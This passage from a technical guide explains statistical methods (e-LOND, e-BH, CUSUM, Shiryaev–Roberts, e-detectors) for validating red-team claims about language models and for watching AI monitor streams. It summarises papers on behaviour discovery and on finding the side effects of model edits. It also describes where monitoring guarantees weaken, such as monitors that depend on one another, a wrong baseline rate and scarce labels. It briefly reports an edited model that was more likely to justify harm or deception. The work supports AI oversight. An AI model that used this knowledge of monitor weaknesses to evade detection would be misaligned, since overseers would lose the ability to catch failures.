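These rules make assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. SAFFRON's FDR guarantee requires the p-values of true null hypotheses to be independent of each other and of all the other p-values. Its guarantee for the modified FDR requires only that each such p-value remain valid given the earlier decisions. LOND also works under one form of positive dependence, in which, roughly, a low p-value on one harmless claim doesn't make high p-values on others more likely.

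Red-team claims can easily break the independence assumption, because two claims tested on the same 100 responses tend to be right or wrong together. A variant called r-LOND allows any dependence, but with the usual settings it divides the level of test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which makes it about five times as strict as LOND by the 100th test.

### e-LOND

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, found a way to keep LOND's levels and still allow any dependence. Their method, e-LOND, replaces the p-value with an e-value, the kind of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. It raises an alert on test t if

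Eₜ ≥ 1/αₜ, where αₜ = α × γₜ × (earlier alerts + 1).

The γs are shares of the allowance that the team fixes in advance, and they add up to at most 1. The proof that the FDR stays within α needs only a few lines:

1. If test i raises a false alert, it adds 1/N to the share of false alerts, where N is the total number of alerts. N is at least the number of alerts before test i, plus one.
2. An alert on test i means that αᵢEᵢ is at least 1. The test therefore adds at most αᵢEᵢ/(earlier alerts + 1), which equals αγᵢEᵢ.
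3. The expected value of Eᵢ is at most 1 if nothing is wrong, so the test adds at most αγᵢ on average.
4. The γs add up to at most 1, so all the tests together add at most α.

The number of earlier alerts cancels in step 2, leaving a constant times one e-value, so it doesn't matter how the tests are related.

| Method | Effect of an alert on later tests | Dependence the FDR guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
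| LOND | Raises every later level | Independence or positive dependence |
| r-LOND | Raises every later level | Any |
| LORD | Restarts the list of levels | Independence |
| SAFFRON | Adds to the allowance | Independence |
| e-LOND | Raises every later level | Any |

Each e-value must still be valid on its own. If testers notice something odd in a set of transcripts and then test it on the same transcripts, the e-value's expected value may be well above 1 even if the oddity is due to chance. They should test each claim on new responses.

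e-LOND is a poor choice when only p-values are available. A common conversion is E = 0.5/√p, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. With α = 0.1 and shares that fall as 1/t², an alert on the first test would need a p-value below 0.0009, whereas LOND and r-LOND would allow one up to 0.061. Xu and Ramdas recommend r-LOND in this case.

### Alpha-death

With γₜ = 6/(π²t²), the shares add up to 1. If α is 0.1, the first test needs an e-value of about 16.4 to raise an alert. The hundredth needs about 164,500 if there have been no alerts, or 16,450 if there have been nine. This loss of power as the allowance runs out is called alpha-death. The shares in an endless list must shrink towards zero to have a finite sum, so some loss is unavoidable, but the team can choose when it happens.

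| How the shares change | First test | 100th test, no earlier alerts | 100th test, nine earlier alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall as 1/t² | 16.4 | 164,500 | 16,450 |
| Fall as 1/t^1.1 | 106 | 16,800 | 1,680 |
| Equal for 100 tests, then zero | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A team that expects about 100 claims a quarter can use equal shares and start a new list each quarter. The FDR limit then applies to each quarter separately.

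How much these thresholds matter depends on whether the team can keep collecting evidence. Suppose each claim is that a model fails on more than 1% of a certain kind of prompt, and the team bets on a failure rate of 10%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 10, and each safe response divides it by 1.1. With a fixed set of 20 prompts, the first claim needs two failures for an alert, and the chance of getting at least that many is 61% if the true failure rate is 10%. The hundredth claim needs six failures if there have been no alerts, and the chance falls to about 1%. Even after nine alerts it needs five, and the chance is 4%.

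If the team can keep sending prompts until the evidence reaches the threshold, the first claim takes 19 to 35 prompts on average, and the hundredth takes 83 to 99. The threshold for the hundredth claim is 10,000 times as high, but the team needs only three to four times as many prompts because the evidence grows exponentially.

Javanmard and Montanari point out that their methods make more discoveries when the most promising hypotheses are tested first. Early alerts then loosen the thresholds for later tests. If one real problem keeps producing alerts, the thresholds can become too loose. Decaying-memory methods limit this by giving old results less weight.

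These rules suit claims better than individual sessions. If the team in the running example gave equal shares to one day's 100,000 sessions, the first alert would need an e-value of one million and the twentieth would need 50,000. A session with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 has a 50% chance of being harmful and is well worth a review, but it would not trigger an alert. An FDR limit of 10% is far stricter than the best division of reviews in the earlier example, where more than half of the reviewed cases are expected to be harmless.

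### Tests that overlap in time

Red teams often test several claims at once. They may start on a second claim while still collecting responses for the first, and the two tests may share prompts or reviewers. Xu and Ramdas call this a doubly sequential setting, because both the hypotheses and the data for each one arrive over time. The overlap casts doubt on any method that assumes independence, but e-LOND's guarantee still holds.

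The proof also allows a threshold to fall while a test is running. The team sets each claim's share γ when its test starts, and can then update the threshold using the latest count of alerts from all the tests. Suppose 100 claims have equal shares, and one claim's evidence has stopped growing at 600. If there have been no alerts, its threshold is 1,000. If another claim then produces the first alert, the threshold drops to 500, and the claim at 600 produces an alert too. Using the latest count requires each bet to be fair given the results of all the tests so far, as does using a running average of several monitors' evidence.

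Xu and Ramdas compared the methods on 1,000 simulated hypotheses with 200 observations each, where every hypothesis depended on its neighbours. They included a version of LORD that is given the range of the dependence and ignores the results it affects. This version did better than e-LOND when the range was short, but e-LOND made more true discoveries once the range reached 150 to 250 hypotheses in each direction, depending on the strength of the signals. e-LOND beat r-LOND throughout. The comparison favours e-LOND somewhat, because good p-values for this kind of sequential data are usually derived from e-values.

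A randomised version of e-LOND multiplies each threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, so an e-value at half its threshold produces an alert half the time. The FDR guarantee still holds. The gain was very small in the simulation above, but on a drug-discovery task the randomised version made the most discoveries and plain e-LOND the fewest, because the e-values there nearly always fell just short of the threshold. A safety team might find it hard to explain why a random number decided whether it acted on a claim.

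*e-GAI* (2025) extends the investing approach to e-values. It requires each e-value to be valid given what came before, a stronger condition than e-LOND's. It is designed to make more discoveries by assigning the levels more efficiently.

### Decisions that can wait

Often nobody needs an answer at once. If the team meets once a week to decide which claims to accept, it can compare all the week's claims with one another. The method for this is e-BH, the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg. With K claims, it finds the largest k for which

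k × (kth largest e-value)/K ≥ 1/α,

and raises alerts on the top k. Like e-LOND, it allows any dependence.

Suppose ten of 100 claims have e-values of 120 and the rest have negligible ones. With α at 0.1, e-BH raises all ten alerts, because 10 × 120/100 is 12, which is above 10. If e-LOND gave each claim an equal share of α, it would raise none, because the first alert would need an e-value of 1,000. e-BH can raise the alerts because it waits until all the claims are in, which lets the ten strong claims lower the threshold for one another.

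Controlling the FDR in each batch doesn't control it over many batches. If nothing is wrong for 30 weeks and each week has an independent 10% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one false alert is 96%. Any alert in that period is false, so the FDR for the combined list is also 96%. To limit the FDR over the whole period, the team can divide α among the weeks, which makes each week's thresholds stricter.

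### FDR control in red-teaming

A red-team finding may be a single striking example or a claim about a pattern. FDR control applies to claims about patterns, since each one is a hypothesis that a test can support or reject. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested how reliable these claims are when a language model proposes them. The researchers checked each proposed pattern in a target model's behaviour on 100 new queries.

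They used five tasks, each with a limited number of queries to the target model:

| Task | Pattern to look for | Query budget |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English | 900 |
| Hedging | Situations in which a model answers without hedging words | 600 |
| Cats | Prompts that produce too many cats of one colour | 400 |
| Handedness | Prompts that produce too many right-handed people | 400 |
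| Symmetry | Patterns that an image model can reflect accurately | 400 |

Claims made without statistical tests were unreliable. The next table shows two of the five untested approaches, along with methods designed for a false discovery rate (FDR) of 10% or that use a fixed evidence threshold. In one untested approach, the target model describes its own behaviour. In the other, an investigating agent sends several rounds of queries and keeps a log.

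| Method | Text tasks: confirmed findings | FDR | Image tasks: confirmed findings | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1.0 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Self-report with e-BH | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| Investigating agent | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigating agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Fixed threshold for each claim | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| Adaptive search with e-BH | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
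| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

Adding e-BH to the untested approaches removed most of the false claims, but it used half the queries for testing and lost 36% of the true findings on average. It also went over the limit on some image tasks. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the claims in those runs were not properly testable.

DISCO, the researchers' own method, is meant to avoid the unnecessarily high thresholds that e-BH can set. With e-BH, the team must fix in advance the maximum number of claims it might test. On the word-count task the maximum was 30, so a search that tested only 12 claims would face thresholds two and a half times as high as necessary. Using the actual number isn't safe in general, because the search might stop early after a lucky result. DISCO therefore limits the information available to the search. It collects evidence on each claim in rounds, and sets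 a claim aside after three rounds or once its evidence reaches 50. In the standard version, the next claim is chosen using only the broad range that each claim's evidence falls in. DISCO's guarantee has a small chance of failing, which averaged about 4% on the text tasks and 2% on the image tasks.

The fixed threshold, which accepts a claim as soon as the claim's evidence reaches 10, did about as well as DISCO on these tasks, although it doesn't guarantee any limit on the FDR. Its low error rate probably means that most of the patterns the agents chose to pursue were real. In a simulation where real patterns were scarce, the fixed threshold exceeded the FDR limit, while DISCO and the adaptive search with e-BH stayed within it. DISCO also had higher coverage in the simulation (the share of planted patterns in which a method found at least one example) than the adaptive search with e-BH, but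 coverage was low for every method.

A search for rare harmful behaviour probably resembles the simulation more than the five tasks, none of which involved harm. An FDR guarantee would matter more in such a search, but the low coverage suggests that a short list of reliable findings may leave out most of the problems. DISCO also found only about one pattern per run on the symmetry task, while the investigating agent found more than two without any guarantee.

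### Finding the side effects of a change

A team that modifies a model may want to know what else has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the original and modified models' answers to the same prompts. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference. Another reads the description and new answers, and rates how likely each answer is to come from the original model. The description passes if these ratings separate the two models' answers better than chance would explain.

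During the search, the system uses an online method, SAFFRON, to decide provisionally which descriptions pass, so that a running summary can steer the search towards new themes. The final report doesn't depend on those decisions. Its descriptions must pass an offline method, Benjamini–Hochberg, with an FDR limit of 5%, applied separately to each set of prompts.

Pope and colleagues tested three changes, with 200 descriptions for each. On average, 146 passed for a model trained on another model's reasoning, 91 for a model with ten edited facts, and about 11 for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The edited model often drifted into unrelated talk of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, which matched some of the edits, and it was also more likely to justify harm or deception. None of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts passed for the model trained to forget Harry Potter, which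 suggests that the system doesn't readily report differences that aren't there.

A description that passes is useful for telling the models apart, but the FDR limit doesn't ensure that it is accurate in every detail. In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to take on a known persona, such as someone who wants power. Nearly all the descriptions passed, but only about 65% of the prompt groups produced one that named the persona. The other groups mostly produced descriptions of related but vaguer traits. The FDR limit also doesn't account for differences between judges. In a separate comparison on the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt set passed with one judge, but only 14 and 17 passed with two others.

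Testing more descriptions also means that each one needs stronger evidence to pass. With 135 descriptions, the judge needs an AUROC of about 0.72 for the first to pass if each has 80 ratings, or about 0.60 if each has 400. A team with a fixed number of queries therefore has to choose between testing many claims and detecting subtle ones.

### Adding a cap on escalations

An FDR limit doesn't cap the number of alerts. Suppose a new model has many weaknesses, and 40 of the quarter's 100 claims produce alerts in one week. At an FDR of 10%, only about four of those alerts would be false. But if each claim takes four reviews to check, the team needs 160 reviews, which would take eight full days at 20 reviews a day. With equal shares, e-LOND's threshold would also have fallen from 1,000 to 24, making new alerts easier to trigger as the queue grew.

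Limiting the workload by checking only the most serious alerts can break the FDR limit. If two of 20 alerts are false, the false share is 10%. But if those two describe catastrophic harm and the team checks only the five most serious alerts, 40% of the alerts it checks are false.

With e-LOND, a small change to the rule keeps the guarantee:

1. Decide how many claims the team can check each day.
2. Escalate a claim only if its e-value reaches the threshold and there is a free place.
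3. Count only escalated claims as earlier alerts when setting later thresholds.

The proof still works, because the cap can only remove alerts and the count in the threshold never exceeds the number of claims already escalated. A claim that doesn't fit under the cap can wait until the next day. If the team escalates at most 20 claims over the whole run, an FDR limit of 10% also means that, on average, at most two of them are false.

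The cap makes the thresholds fall more slowly. The equivalent change in e-BH is to limit the number of alerts and require the stricter threshold for that number. In the earlier example, ten claims with e-values of 120 all passed together. With a cap of five, each claim would need an e-value of 200, and none would pass. The team could then collect more evidence on the strongest five, as long as its sequential tests remain valid when continued.

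The team can favour serious harms without breaking the guarantee by giving them larger shares of the allowance before testing starts. If ten of the 100 places on the list are for catastrophic harms and get half of the allowance, the threshold for a first alert falls from 1,000 to 200 for those ten and rises to 1,800 for the other 90.

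## Watching many streams with no end date

A monitor's stream has no set end point, unlike a test of a claim, which ends when the team accepts or drops the claim. The share of sessions the monitor flags may stay normal for months and then rise on a date nobody knows in advance. Change detection is meant to raise an alarm soon after such a rise and seldom before it.

The e-processes in the flag-rate example were slow to detect late changes because they either lost evidence during quiet periods or staked less and less on new bets. Two older methods stake a full unit on every new bet.

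### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The earliest control charts, from the 1920s and 1930s, judged each measurement on its own, which Halme and Koivunen note can make small changes very slow to detect. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which Page published in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts method of the 1960s add up evidence over time instead. Let L be how many times more likely an observation is after the change than before it. In the flag-rate example, where the rate rises from 1% to 2%, L is 2 for a flagged session and 0.98/0.99 for an unflagged one. Both methods start at zero and update as follows:

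CUSUM: new evidence = L × max(old evidence, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: new evidence = L × (old evidence + 1)

| Session | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Flagged | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Not flagged | 3.96 | 6.93 |
| Not flagged | 3.92 | 7.85 |

CUSUM raises the stake to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new stake of 1 at every session and keeps all the earlier ones running. Its value is the sum, over every possible starting session, of the evidence gathered since that session, and the CUSUM value is the largest term in that sum. With either method, evidence of a change after months of quiet therefore doesn't have to make up for the evidence lost in those months.

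However, neither measure is an e-process. If nothing is wrong, the expected Shiryaev–Roberts value grows by 1 per session and reaches 100,000 after a day. If the team watches for long enough, it should expect a false alarm at any fixed threshold, and the threshold can only control how long that takes.

### Run length and delay

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, gave this kind of measure a general definition. An e-detector is a non-negative running measure M that starts at zero and, as long as nothing has changed, satisfies

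expected value of M when the team stops ≤ expected time until it stops

for every stopping rule that uses only what has happened so far. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both qualify. Suppose the team stops when M first reaches a threshold b. M is then at least b, so the expected time until that false alarm is also at least b. In other words, the threshold is a guaranteed minimum for the average run length (ARL).

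A team watching a stream of 100,000 sessions a day would set the threshold at 3 million to have at most one false alarm per 30 days on average. If the flag rate doubled to 2%, CUSUM would reach the threshold after about 3,800 sessions, or 55 minutes, however long the stream had been running. Shiryaev–Roberts would reach it sooner, because its value is never below CUSUM's.

Longer average run lengths (ARLs) between false alarms add little detection delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 590 sessions, or eight and a half minutes, because the evidence grows exponentially after a change. More generally, Halme and Koivunen state that when the ARL is long, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below log(ARL)/I, where I is the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence per observation. They simulated a stream whose mean rises by half a standard deviation, which makes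 I 0.125, so a tenfold increase in ARL adds about 18 observations. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when the change came later.

Unlike the classical methods, e-detectors don't require exact distributions before and after the change. Shin and colleagues tracked the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was −1 or lower. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, their detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the Cavaliers. As with e-processes, a monitoring team can average several e-detectors to cover different possible flag rates.

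A long ARL alone gives weak protection because it is only an average. A rule that raises an alarm at the first hourly check 99% of the time, and otherwise waits 72,000 hours, has an ARL of about 721 hours. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors exclude such rules. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b, so a threshold set for a 30-day ARL limits the chance of a false alarm on the first day to 3.3%. If the team chooses the end time as it goes along, the same limit holds with the expected end time in place of t. Conversely, Ramdas proves that any alarm rule that keeps this limit for every such choice is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

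### Why the first alarm can break an FDR limit

The team now wants to watch many streams and know which ones have changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that if the team may act on its first alert, it can't combine a long ARL with a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR).

Suppose no stream ever changes. If the ARL is finite, an alert is still certain to come eventually, and a team that stops at that alert has a report in which every entry is false. Its FDR and its chance of at least one false alert (FWER) are therefore both one. Raising the threshold delays the report but doesn't make it more accurate.

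Limiting the FDR at each fixed time doesn't solve the problem. In one simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran a method by Gandy and Lau with a 5% limit on 100 streams that never changed. At observations 100, 200 and 400, the method listed at least one stream in about 5% of runs, as intended. But when they stopped each run at its first alert, or at observation 400 if there was none, 91% of runs ended in a false report.

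### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose measuring the error relative to how long the team has been watching. They call this error over patience (EOP):

EOP = the highest possible value of (error when the team stops) / (expected time until it stops)

The highest value is over all possible times at which the streams might change and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. The error can be the FDR, the FWER or the expected number of false alerts (PFER). If the EOP is at most α, the error is at most αB for any stopping rule with an expected duration of at most B. A team that can tolerate an error of q over an expected duration of B should therefore set

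α = q/B.

Suppose the company in the running example has five products, each with 20,000 sessions a day and all four monitors. That makes 20 streams. The team updates each stream's evidence once an hour and can tolerate one false report per 720 hours, or 30 days. Here a false report means one stream that the team reports as changed when it hasn't. Then α is 1/720, and the team reports a stream when its e-detector reaches

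20 × 720 = 14,400.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas call this rule e-d-Bonferroni. It is an ordinary set of parallel charts with a common threshold. Deriving its PFER bound takes four steps. Let K be the number of streams.

1. The team reports a stream only if its evidence M is at least K/α. Each false report therefore counts for at most αM/K.
2. An unchanged stream's expected evidence when the team stops is at most the expected time until it stops.
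3. Each unchanged stream therefore adds at most α/K times the expected duration to the expected number of false reports.
4. Adding up the K streams gives at most α times the expected duration.

With α at 1/720 and an expected duration of 720 hours, the team should expect at most one false report. If it stops after 72 hours on average, it should expect at most 0.1 false reports. The proof doesn't require the streams to be independent.

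Adjusting for 20 streams adds little delay. Each product has about 833 sessions an hour, so a flag rate of 2% instead of 1% adds about 3.3 to the logarithm of the evidence every hour. The alert threshold is 14,400, which has a logarithm of 9.6, so the alert comes after three or four hours. With a threshold of 720 for each stream, it would come about an hour earlier, but the team could then expect up to 20 false reports in 720 hours.

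With Shiryaev–Roberts, the guaranteed threshold is much closer to the threshold actually needed than it is with CUSUM. In one experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used simulations to find the threshold that gives 50 streams an ARL of 1,000. For changes of 0.4 standard deviations, it was about 37,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts and 2,400 for CUSUM, while the guarantee would require 50,000. Shiryaev–Roberts is therefore the better choice for a team that relies on the guarantee instead of simulations.

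### When several streams change together

A faulty new model version would probably affect several products at once. The e-d-BH rule takes advantage of this by applying e-BH, the batch method for red-team claims, to the e-detectors. At each check it finds the largest r for which

rth largest evidence ≥ K/(αr),

and reports the top r streams. It limits the EOP for the FDR instead of the PFER. The proof is nearly the same: when the team reports N streams, each false one adds 1/N to the false share, and its evidence is at least K/(αN).

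The team can't reuse its setting of α = 1/720, because over 720 hours that setting gives an FDR limit of 100%, which allows every report to be false. For a limit of 10%, α is 0.1/720, or 1/7,200, which gives the following thresholds.

| Streams reported together | Evidence each one needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144,000 |
| 2 | 72,000 |
| 5 | 28,800 |
| 10 | 14,400 |

Suppose the reviewer of agents' actions has evidence of 30,000 on all five products. The e-d-BH rule reports all five, while e-d-Bonferroni with the same α reports none. But e-d-BH doesn't cap the number of false reports, and real changes make them easier to trigger. If nothing changes, the expected time to the first false report is at least 7,200 hours. If up to four streams really change, that guarantee falls to 1,440 hours, because one false report among five means only 20% of the reports are false. With e-d-Bonferroni, the guaranteed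 time to the first false report stays the same however many other streams change.

The team may only need to know that something has gone wrong, for example to pause the rollout of a new version. It can then add up the evidence from all 20 streams and raise an alarm when the total reaches K/α. With α at 1/720, the threshold is 14,400 and the ARL is at least 720 hours. Three streams at 5,000 each would raise the alarm, although none of them would trigger a report alone.

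Identifying which streams changed can take much longer than detecting that any did. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared methods with ARLs of about 1,000 on 50 streams. When 25 streams changed by 0.4 standard deviations, a method that adds up the logarithms of the CUSUM values detected a change after 8 observations on average, while e-d-BH, which identifies the changed streams, took 27. When only five streams changed, the averages were much closer, at 37 and 44. Methods with similar ARLs can also differ in how often they raise early false alarms. Two other methods, designed to raise a single overall alarm, did so before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with 2.6% for e-d-BH.

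### Reports at fixed times

A team that reviews its streams at a set time, such as every Monday at nine, instead of acting on the first alert needs a limit on the FDR at that time. Lee, Chen and Li (2025) developed a method for this, called SHEREF, in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*. It divides each stream's Shiryaev–Roberts value by the time since monitoring began, which gives an e-value, and then applies e-BH. To flag r of K streams at time t, each flagged stream's Shiryaev–Roberts value must be at least Kt/(qr), where q is the FDR limit.

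In the 20-stream example with a limit of 10%, a single stream needs evidence of 14,400 after 72 hours, 144,000 after 720 hours and about 1.75 million after a year. SHEREF is therefore faster than e-d-BH during the first 720 hours, but slower afterwards if the team keeps e-d-BH at the same setting. SHEREF's limit applies separately at each fixed time, so it doesn't cover a team that waits for the first alert.

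SHEREF also lets streams join and leave, which suits a company that launches and retires products. The team must set K in advance to the largest number of streams it will ever watch at once. It can use past results to decide which streams to add or drop, but not information about future results. A stream's evidence doesn't change while the stream is inactive.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a network of 100 active sensors, replacing each one when the method detected a change in it. With the FDR limited to 10%, the basic method's highest FDR at any time was 1.3%, so it was very cautious. Of the sensors it hadn't reported, 21% had changed, compared with 35% and 53% for two older methods. A boosted version lowered this share to 11% and had an FDR of 8.1%, but its guarantee requires observations that are independent over time and positively related across sensors. In a harder test with dependence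 over time, 45% of the sensors the basic method hadn't reported had changed. All these tests gave the methods the correct distributions for before and after a change, which a monitoring team would have to estimate.

A team that wants an ordinary error limit to hold whenever it stops watching can use e-processes with shrinking stakes instead of e-detectors. In the 20-stream example, this would keep the expected number of false reports at one or less, even over years. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that late changes then need more evidence. For a change at hour 720, the bet that starts at that moment would have to grow to about 10 million instead of 14,400. If the flag rate doubles, this adds only about two hours to the delay, because a busy product produces so much evidence each hour. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, and the bets are tuned to that rise, the delay would grow from about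 60 hours to about 100.

### How the methods compare in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the methods on 100 independent streams of 400 normally distributed scores each, with an error limit of 5%. At observation 101, the mean score rose by half a standard deviation in 10 or 50 of the streams. The table gives the chance of at least one alert in a run without changes, and the average number of observations after the change until a method listed 80% of the changed streams at the same time.

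| Method | Threshold | Any alert if nothing changes | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 800,000 | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 800,000/r | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| SHEREF | 2,000t/r | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

The separate charts account for the length of monitoring but not for the number of streams, and almost every run without changes ended in a false alert. With 50 changed streams, e-d-BH needed about a third less time than e-d-Bonferroni. SHEREF was faster still, but it had a 5.9% chance of a false alert, which is above 5% but allowed by its fixed-time guarantee.

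When 50 streams changed, e-d-BH made its first report about 29 observations later. A version of Gandy and Lau's method, with a stricter limit to make it safe at the first alert, took 38 or 39. The first report usually contained few of the changed streams, and e-d-BH's contained only two on average. A team that investigates a first alert should therefore also look at related streams, even if they are still below the threshold.

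Flag counts in a real stream are whole numbers and often depend on the previous hour's count. The researchers simulated such counts for 20 to 500 streams, with changes in either 10% or 50% of them. When half the streams changed, e-d-BH detected about the same share of changes regardless of the number of streams, while e-d-Bonferroni detected a smaller share as the number grew. Many changes in streams with low counts were still undetected after 100 observations, which supports the earlier advice to count flags at a loose threshold.

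Theory predicts these delays fairly well. For normally distributed scores that rise by μ standard deviations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

2 log(1/α)/μ²

as α shrinks, and that both e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni achieve it. With the settings in the table, this gives 72 observations. Replacing 1/α with e-d-Bonferroni's actual threshold of 800,000 gives 109, close to the simulated 104 and 112. Their guarantee for a finite number of observations is much looser. To be at least 90% sure that e-d-BH lists 40 of 50 changed streams, the formula requires about 280 observations, although the simulated average was 77.

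### Conditions for the guarantee

An EOP limit applies to an average over many possible runs, so it still allows false entries to cluster. The team with 20 streams would average one false entry even if all 20 entries were false in 5% of its reports and none were false in the rest. Such clusters could well occur when streams share a monitor or a model.

The limit also covers only the streams that are above the threshold when the team stops. A stream's evidence can cross the threshold on Monday and drop below it on Tuesday. If the team keeps a list of every stream that has ever crossed, the limit may not hold for that list. For e-d-Bonferroni, Ramdas's inequality partly covers such a list. An unchanged stream has at most a 720 in 14,400 chance, or 5%, of crossing within 720 hours, so the team should expect at most one of the 20 to do so. This argument doesn't work for e-d-BH, because its threshold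 depends on the other streams. Neither rule's guarantee covers streams that change more than once, or a detector that the team restarts after an alert.

Each e-detector must also remain valid given the past results of all the streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas illustrate this with two streams, one of which always shows the other's next value. Someone who sees both can stop just before a jump, so a detector that is valid when its stream is watched alone becomes invalid. AI monitors could have a weaker version of this problem. Suppose an input classifier flags some odd but harmless jobs at two o'clock, and an action reviewer flags the same jobs when they finish at three. Given the two o'clock results, the reviewer's chance of a flag is above its normal 1%, so its bet is no longer fair. The team could avoid this particular link by waiting until the jobs finish and assigning both scores to the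 hour in which each job started. The guarantee still holds if monitors agree with one another within the same hour.

Errors in the assumed normal rate do more damage here than in the single e-process, because each hour's evidence comes from multiplying hundreds of factors together. If the team assumes a normal rate of 1% when the true rate is 1.2%, a product's hourly factor has an expected value of about 5.4 instead of 1, and the guarantee no longer holds.

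### When labels are scarce

A monitor's flags require no extra work, but the flag rate can rise without any harm, for example when customers start a new kind of project. The team needs people to label sessions to find out whether the failure rate itself has risen. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studied how a limit on labels affects the delay in detecting a rise. In this setting, an alarm is false if the failure rate is still within a chosen limit when the alarm is raised, even if the inputs have changed.

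If a team labels every hundredth session and the failure rate rises just after a label, it waits 99 sessions before it gets any new information. Cao proves that no rule can avoid this kind of wait if it decides when to label using only earlier labels. Suppose the rule labels a share b of sessions in normal times and raises an alarm at a threshold of A. When A is large, its worst-case delay is at least about

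log(A)/h + 1/b,

where h is the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence per label. With 20 reviews per 100,000 sessions, 1/b is 5,000 sessions, or 72 minutes.

For a team with a strict daily cap, the delay is far longer than the formula gives. The formula counts only labels in normal times against the budget, so the rule may label every session once evidence of a change starts to build. Suppose the team always reviews 20 random sessions a day, and a common failure rises from 10% of sessions to 14%. The team accepts one false alarm per 100 days, which is one per 2,000 labels. Ramdas shows that a detector that updates only when a sample arrives can measure its run length in samples, so the threshold is 2,000. Each label adds about 0.008 to the logarithm of CUSUM's evidence, so an alarm takes about 950 labels, or 47 days. With 200 reviews a day and the same limit of one false alarm per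 100 days, an alarm would take about six days.

Splitting 20 reviews among five products would slow detection further if only one product had changed. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule that samples one stream until its CUSUM evidence reaches the alarm threshold or falls back to its starting level, and then moves to the next. This concentrates the samples on whichever stream looks suspicious. When only one stream can be sampled at a time and false alarms are rare, the rule's delay is close to the shortest possible.

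Cao's own remedy is a rule that labels everything when recent inputs look different from normal, but only the labels can trigger the alarm. Cao tested it on two models that use US census data to predict income and travel time respectively. The models were trained on Californian data, and the harmful changes were switches to other states where they made more errors. When it labelled 1% of sessions in normal times, the rule detected the rise in income errors after 1,063 to 2,030 observations. At 0.2%, it took 1,245 to 2,230. Across both models, the best of three rules that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, with the largest gaps at the smallest labelling budgets.

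The method has two serious weaknesses for a team with few reviewers. First, it doesn't trigger labelling if the failure rate rises but the inputs look the same. In the travel-time test with the smallest budget, the rule missed all 500 such changes within 200,000 observations. Adding a second channel that relied on past labels reduced the number missed to 49. Second, harmless shifts can trigger far too much labelling. When Cao switched the income model to data from Washington, DC, its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but the rule sent about 99.8% of observations for labelling. In the running example, that would mean nearly 100,000 reviews a day for a team that can do 20.

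## What to do when a signal stays active

Most guarantees for change detection concern the first alert. After that, a detector's evidence often stays above the alert threshold, which makes the alert a persistent signal. If the team in the running example updates its 20 streams every hour, a detector that alerts at every update produces 24 alerts a day. The team has 20 reviews a day, so a single stream can use up the whole budget with alerts that mostly repeat the first.

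The alerts can also continue after their cause has ended. Suppose a product's flag rate doubles from 1% to 2% for one day and then returns to normal. The logarithm of CUSUM's evidence grows by about 3.3 an hour during that day and shrinks by about 2.6 an hour afterwards, so the detector would keep alerting for about 26 hours after the rate returned to normal.

### Three causes and a random sample

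Suppose a monitor normally flags 200 of one product's 20,000 daily sessions, or 1%, and now flags 600 every day, or 3%. The increase has three likely causes. A new version of the agent may be doing harm, which will continue until someone fixes it. Ordinary use may have changed harmlessly, for example because a new customer does security research. Or the monitor may be faulty, for example because a supplier has updated the model behind it.

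The team can usually tell these causes apart by reading 20 random flagged sessions and rerunning the monitor on some old sessions. The table shows what to expect if one cause explains the whole rise.

| Cause | 20 random flagged sessions | Old sessions scored again |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing harm | About 13 are harmful | Same scores as before |
| Changed but harmless baseline | Almost none are harmful, and about 13 are a new kind of work | Same scores as before |
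| Faulty monitor | Almost none are harmful, and all are familiar kinds of work | Different scores |

The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring sessions may not be typical of the 400 extra flags. A small sample is enough if the team only wants to know whether harm is the main cause. If harm explained the whole rise, two-thirds of the flagged sessions would be harmful, and a random sample of five would have only a 0.4% chance of including no harmful sessions.

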